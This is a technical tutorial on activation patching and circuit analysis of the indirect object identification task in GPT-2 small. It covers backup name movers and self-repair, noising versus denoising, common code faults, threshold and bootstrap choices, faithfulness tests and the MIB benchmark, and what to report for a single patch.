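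### Backup heads as an imperfect OR gate

Noising has the opposite weakness when another component can take over. The notebook demonstrates this with head 9.9, the strongest name mover, by setting its output to zero at END. This is an ablation rather than a patch from a corrupted prompt, but it asks the same question about what the model needs. The head contributes 2.99 directly, so if nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall from 3.55 to 0.57. It actually falls to 2.92. (The notebook's text gives 2.99 for this result, but its printed output shows 2.92. The 2.99 is the head's direct contribution.)

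The rest of the model thus compensated for 2.35 of the missing 2.99, or 79%. The contribution of negative name mover 10.7 became less negative by about 1, and backup name mover 10.10 added about 0.8. Smaller changes in other heads account for most of the remainder. Without head 9.9, the final normalisation also divides by a slightly smaller number, which scales up every other contribution by about 4%. This adds only about 0.02 to the 0.57 that was left.

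Someone who relied on the ablation alone would conclude that head 9.9 provides 18% of the answer. Wang and colleagues found an even smaller drop, 5%, when they ablated all three name movers, but they used averages over ABC prompts instead of zeros, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a name mover and its backup as an OR gate, since either can produce the answer. The analogy explains why noising underestimates name movers, but it is inexact. In a true OR gate both inputs are 1 in the clean run, whereas a backup head may do little until the name mover fails. Nanda calls the first arrangement parallel redundancy and the second serial redundancy. Here is an idealised serial backup, with an ABC prompt as the corrupted prompt:

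| Run | Name mover | Backup head | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising the name mover | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising the backup head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising the name mover | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising the backup head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The student can find the name mover by denoising but not by noising. Neither direction reveals the backup head if the student patches one head at a time. The backup head's clean output is 0, so copying that output into the corrupted run restores nothing. If the two heads had formed a parallel OR gate, denoising would have revealed both. To find a serial backup, the student has to disable the name movers first and then look for heads whose contributions have changed, which is how Wang and colleagues found their backup heads.

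Real backup heads aren't completely inactive beforehand. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified, four already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to IO and the subject and copied both, one mostly copied S1, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied S2. The circuit therefore contains both kinds of redundancy.

*Copy Suppression* separates two mechanisms behind the compensation. The two negative heads have less to suppress without the name movers' prediction, and they accounted for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers predict, so when that prediction disappears, they attend to the name more and copy it more. The part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary" in the vocabulary didn't fully explain this response, so the backup heads must also react to something else.

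The negative heads' response doesn't fit an OR gate, because they offset added signals as well as missing ones. As the second sweep suggested, they can undo part of the effect of restoring 9.9, so denoising, like noising, can underestimate a name mover's effect. On the notebook's exchanged pairs, the two methods must underestimate it by exactly the same amount on average.

Redundancy can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their outputs with an OR. Either circuit can perform the task alone, so either one passes a test that corrupts everything outside it. They suggest disabling the same components in both the proposed circuit and the full model. If the proposed circuit includes only one of the two parallel circuits, disabling that one stops the proposed circuit from performing the task,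 but the full model still can by using the other.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simplified IOI circuit without backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit. But when whole classes of heads were removed from both the full model and the simplified circuit, the full model did much better. Testing every set of heads would take too long, since the complete circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

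### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in language models trained without dropout. When one attention layer was ablated on factual recall prompts, another attention layer compensated. Dropout may still encourage backup heads in GPT-2, but it isn't necessary for self-repair.

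McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's most likely token, much as head 10.7 does. This suggests a general source of compensation. If a later layer suppresses whatever the model is about to predict, weakening the prediction also weakens the suppression. Most of the ablations in their study affected only a few later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda take a compensation rate of about 70% from this work, close to the 79% for head 9.9. They find this reassuring because the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see.

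In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. They replaced the outputs of single heads in Pythia-1B over 1 million tokens of its training data. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to measure repair of what the head actually does rather than noise. They compared the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect, much as the notebook compares 2.92 with 0.57.

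Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair across model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. A student therefore can't correct a noising score by assuming that a fixed 70% of the effect is missing. Measuring a head's direct contribution on the same prompts shows how much compensation took place.

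The cause is still uncertain. Nanda offers what he calls a wild guess based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Two features that share neurons interfere when both are present, and a backup could protect the model against this interference. None of these experiments tests the idea.

### Starting with denoising or with noising

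Nanda's tutorials start with denoising. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda argues that showing an activation is sufficient to restore the answer is much stronger evidence than showing only that it matters. Many changes can break an answer, including ones unrelated to the task, but few single activations can turn the wrong answer into the right one. Nanda still considers both directions informative.

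Heimersheim usually teaches noising first, because it has worked better for him in practice. Noising finds all the inputs to an AND gate, including components that can't restore the answer on their own. Automated circuit discovery mostly uses noising, according to Chen and colleagues. Heimersheim also advises checking both directions. While studying how a small model completes Python docstrings, he and a colleague made nearly all their plots in both directions, then kept the ones that contained all the information.

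On the notebook's exchanged pairs, this disagreement makes no practical difference. Every average score measures both restoration and breakage, so denoising can't provide stronger evidence than noising. A student would do better to run the second sweep with a different corrupted prompt.

With ABC prompts the direction of the patch matters, so it is useful to compare the noising and denoising maps. A head that scores high in both, such as a name mover, probably carries the answer itself. A head that scores high only when noised probably depends on something else that the ABC prompt also corrupted, as the S-inhibition heads do. If a head scores high only when denoised, the model may have a substitute for it, and a useful next experiment would be to corrupt the head together with its likely substitutes.

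## Checking a patching result before believing it

Faulty code can produce a heat map that looks reasonable, so someone marking the exercise should first check the two baselines and the cells whose scores are known in advance, before asking whether the listed heads matter and whether together they explain the behaviour.

### Code faults and their symptoms

The table assumes that the student is denoising on S2-swapped prompts and plotting the recovery score.

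| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The student re-labels the answer tokens for the corrupted run | Both baselines are positive and the denominator is near 0 | Print both baselines, which should have opposite signs |
| The two names have different numbers of tokens | Patching S2 before layer 0 doesn't score 1, and late patches at the last position do little | Print both prompts token by token |
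| The student copies corrupted activations into the clean run | Patches with no effect score 1 instead of 0 | Look at positions 0 to 9 |
| The cache and the patched run come from the same prompt | Every cell scores 0 | Look at S2 in layer 0 |
| A hook from an earlier run is still attached | Scores depend on the order of the sweep | Rerun the unpatched corrupted prompt after the sweep |
| A hook overwrites the cache | The same patch gives a different score the second time | Compare the cache before and after the sweep |

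Names with different token counts can misalign a patch. Suppose the indirect object's name takes two tokens and the subject's takes one. The S2-swapped prompt contains the longer name twice, so it is one token longer than the clean prompt. The clean activation from " to" then goes into the position of " bag". At S2, the clean vector replaces the first token of the longer name but leaves the second in place. Patching all positions at once would expose the mismatch by crashing, unless padding has made the two prompts the same length.

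When Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark's IOI sentences, they put every name into the prompt "I am {name}" and checked that it was a single token in each of their models. A student can run the same check in a few lines of code. The name should have a space before it, as it does in the IOI sentences.

Swapping the clean and corrupted runs can be harder to spot. On the notebook's exchanged pairs, if the student keeps the recovery formula, each averaged cell shows 1 minus its correct value. If the student also switches to the noising score, the averaged map is exactly right, so the mistake can't be seen in it. With ABC prompts, the same mistake produces a map that differs from the correct one but may not look wrong.

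Caches usually get overwritten because PyTorch, the library underneath TransformerLens, doesn't copy a tensor when code gives it a second name. A hook that edits an activation in place may therefore also edit the stored version. A student might also write the copy backwards, from the run into the cache. That patch then scores 0, and the clean vector is lost for every later run. Storing a clone of each activation prevents the first problem, and comparing the cache before and after the sweep reveals both.

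### How a threshold shapes the list of heads

The TransformerLens notebook lists ten heads chosen by eye. Zhang and Nanda used the same kind of corruption with a two-standard-deviation threshold and found only seven of them. The missing three are duplicate-token head 3.0, induction head 6.9 and S-inhibition head 7.3. Zhang and Nanda also used 500 prompts, compared with the notebook's eight, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

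A made-up example shows how such a rule drops heads. Suppose eight heads score 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, two score −0.25 and −0.30, and the other 134 score 0. The upper threshold is then 0.13, so the heads at 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 fail. If the head at 0.35 and the two negative heads scored 0 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.096, and the heads at 0.12 and 0.10 would pass with the same scores as before.

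The rule doesn't control false positives either. If no head mattered and the 144 scores were normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would still pass. The seven heads Zhang and Nanda found are clearly not noise, because all of them are among the circuit's 26, which would happen only about three times in a million if seven heads were picked at random. But Zhang and Nanda call the list far from complete, point to the missing name movers, and conclude that finding the full circuit takes both manual inspection and path patching.

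A head missing from such a list scored below the threshold, but a marker should not conclude that it plays no role. If the student plots all 144 scores in order and draws the cut-off on the plot, a reader can see whether the cut-off falls in a wide gap or between two nearly equal scores.

### Showing the spread over prompts

Two heads can have the same average score for very different reasons. These scores are made up, using the notebook's four pairs of prompts:

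| Pair | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Tom and James | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Dan and Sid | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Martin and Amy | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.004 | 0.11 |

A heat map of means gives heads A and B the same colour, even though head A makes a small, steady contribution and head B seems to matter only for John and Mary. With four pairs, we can't tell whether head B's pattern is due to the names, the template or chance.

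With four pairs, the student can print all the values. With hundreds of prompts, a bootstrap is more useful. The student draws prompts at random from the set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the scores, and repeats this many times. This needs no new model runs if the student has saved the logit differences for each prompt. If the prompts come in pairs with the names exchanged, drawing whole pairs is better because fixed preferences for one name still cancel. The more often a head passes the threshold across the resampled sets, the more secure its place on the list.

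Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to circuits. They resampled their IOI prompts 100 times and ran a gradient-based circuit search on GPT-2 small each time. The resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.67, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 80% of their connections. They tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard similarity of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, so even this much-studied example falls short. The average for Llama-3.2-1B was only 0.39.

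Fresh sets of prompts and paraphrased prompts gave more similar circuits in GPT-2 small, at 0.88 and 0.89. It is odd that resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than using different ones. Part of the reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and repeats fill the remaining places.

Measuring spread can also improve the result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which teams searched for circuits on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well, as did combining several search methods.

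### From single heads to a whole set

A student who has found ten heads may want to add up their scores and say how much of the behaviour they explain. This works only if the heads act independently. For two heads A and B, the student can measure the departure from independence:

interaction = score(A and B together) − score(A) − score(B)

The table gives idealised denoising scores.

| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
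|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A passes the whole signal to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In IOI, S-inhibition heads feed name movers, so adding their scores counts some of the same information twice. Ten heads make 45 pairs, which is a manageable number of runs, but pairs can't reveal an effect that needs three heads at once. The direct approach is to test the whole set together. Miller and colleagues list four ways to do it:

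| Starting prompt | What the experimenter replaces | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The model loses the answer |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The model recovers the answer |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The model keeps the answer |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The model still fails |

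Researchers usually call the result of the third test the circuit's faithfulness. The second test looks similar but is easier to pass, because clean information from the circuit's heads can travel through connections that aren't in the proposed circuit. The third test blocks those routes by replacing the value of every connection outside the circuit with its corrupted value.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used the third test with S2-swapped prompts. For each of several Pythia models, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The choice of 80% matters, because the last few percentage points can be expensive. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts the connections needed for IOI in a standard model and in one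 trained to resist adversarial inputs:

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at a 70% target, but its circuit is eight times as large at 95%. A claim that one model has a "simpler circuit" than another therefore means little without the target. The paper treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit, which would rule out the 80% target that Tigges and colleagues used.

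### What moves the 87%

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the 26-head circuit depends on how they ran the test. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the method.

| Change to the original test | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Take replacement values from one ABC prompt instead of an average | Lower |
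| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject first, like the shops sentence | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The first row is the hardest to reconcile with the original result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so a test on connections at those positions matches their hypothesis best. That test gives a score above 100%, so the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. In the second row, the drop was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues replaced whole heads but not when they replaced connections.

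The results also vary widely around the average. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to 0. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

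The 87% figure is still valid, but only for one precisely specified test, and Miller and colleagues found that seven well-known papers, including the IOI paper, all used different tests. Such differences can also make a good method look bad. An earlier study graded three automated search methods on tiny transformers with known circuits, and none fully recovered those circuits. The reference circuits assumed that activations are set to zero, while the methods replaced them with activations from another prompt or approximated doing so. All three methods found the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit assumed the same kind of replacement and two of the methods had been adapted to score connections.

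Someone marking the IOI exercise could make the same mistake by using the 26 heads as an answer key. Wang and colleagues found those heads by path patching with ABC prompts, so a student who correctly patches whole heads with S2-swapped prompts can still miss the previous-token heads.

### The benchmark's corrupted prompts and scores

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) partly to standardise these choices. Its IOI sentences are built from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. The training, validation and test sets share none of these, so a circuit can't score well by fitting particular names.

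Each sentence has eight fixed corrupted versions. Seven come from every combination of three operations: exchanging the first two names, changing S2 to the other name, and replacing both names with random ones. The eighth changes S2 to a third name, as in "John and Mary ... Alice". Mueller and colleagues call this "ABC", but it keeps both candidate names, unlike Wang and colleagues' ABC prompts. The circuit-finding part of the benchmark uses only this version, so its results aren't directly comparable with tests that replace all three names.

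For a circuit C, the full model N and a model ∅ in which every component has its corrupted value, faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference. This is the recovery score applied to a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues' percentage is simply m(C) / m(N). The two agree when m(∅) is 0, as it roughly is if the corrupted prompt favours neither name. They disagree on S2-swapped prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.09, in a model with 3.55, gets 87% by the simple ratio but (3.09 + 3.55) / 7.10 = 94% by the benchmark's formula.

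Mueller and colleagues define m using the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and corrupted prompts, but "John and Mary ... Alice" has no correct answer, so the second token is unspecified. The natural choice is the original subject's name, and anyone reproducing the score should check that the code uses it.

The benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculates two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, which looks excellent, but CMD would be 0.2, which shows the mismatch with the full model.

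Both areas weight equal ranges of circuit size equally, so circuits with at least half of the connections determine about half the score, and those with less than 1% determine about a hundredth of it. The scores are suitable for comparing search methods, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular small circuit is right.

### Prompts that repeat both names

A circuit can also pass every test on its own template and fail on a slightly different sentence. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) repeated the indirect object's name as well as the subject's, by inserting a short sentence about Mary being happy between the trip to the store and John's gift. Another version mentions Mary a third time. If the model simply excluded any repeated name, it would have no name left to choose.

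| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Circuit with added connections | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 | 1.621 | 0.77 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 | 0.974 | 0.79 |

The full model gets less certain as the mentions of Mary accumulate, as Wang and colleagues had also found. The original circuit barely changes, and it outperforms the model because the test itself reveals which name is the subject. The circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from S2, where the subject repeats, and the test replaces all other paths with averages, so the heads can't detect that "Mary" repeats too. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it strongly favours the subject.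 Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking".

Adding ten connections that start from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference down towards the model's. The version with three mentions needed 20, and neither version needed new heads. The search began from the original circuit, which made it more likely to find the same heads reused, but path patching across all the model's heads also found no new name movers. The model thus seems to use the same heads on these sentences, but the original list of connections is incomplete for them.

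It is less clear how the model chooses when both names are repeated. With two mentions of each, its average logit difference was 2.83 when the indirect object came first and 1.20 when the subject did. Nainani and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from previous-token head 2.2, which attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first, but they leave the full mechanism to later work. The gap is another reason to report the two name orders separately.

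An informal experiment posted on a forum in August 2026 tested a milder repetition, in which the characters visit "Mary Park" instead of, say, "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs of prompts, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average (standard deviation 0.84). The duplicate-token heads responded strongly to the extra "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2. This is consistent with the idea that detecting a repeat isn't enough to suppress a name. The result is preliminary because the pairs reuse eight templates and 16 pairs of names, and the experiment measured attention without patching anything. A park's name may also affect the model differently from a sentence about Mary.

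A patching result can also be tested on a different model. Tigges and colleagues followed IOI circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads gained and lost roles, sometimes late in training, but the overall method of solving the task stayed much the same. A description such as "copies the name it attends to" is therefore more likely to hold in other models than a label such as 9.9, which identifies a head in one trained model.

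### What to report for one patch

A complete report lets someone else rerun the patch and recalculate its score. The result in this example is made up, but the baselines come from the notebook.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The notebook's eight, including "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" |
| Corruption | S2 changed to the other name: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to" |
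| Direction | Clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) |
| Metric | Logit of the clean prompt's answer minus logit of the other name, at END; recovery score, averaged before dividing |
| Baselines | Clean 3.55, corrupted −3.55 |
| Site | Output of head 8.6, all positions together |
| Result | Patched logit difference −2.03, recovery score 0.21 |
| Spread | Scores for the four pairs: 0.18, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 |

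If the student picked the head from a sweep, they should also report how many heads they tested and what rule they used to choose this one. The highest of 144 noisy scores is likely an overestimate, so the student should measure the chosen head again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.
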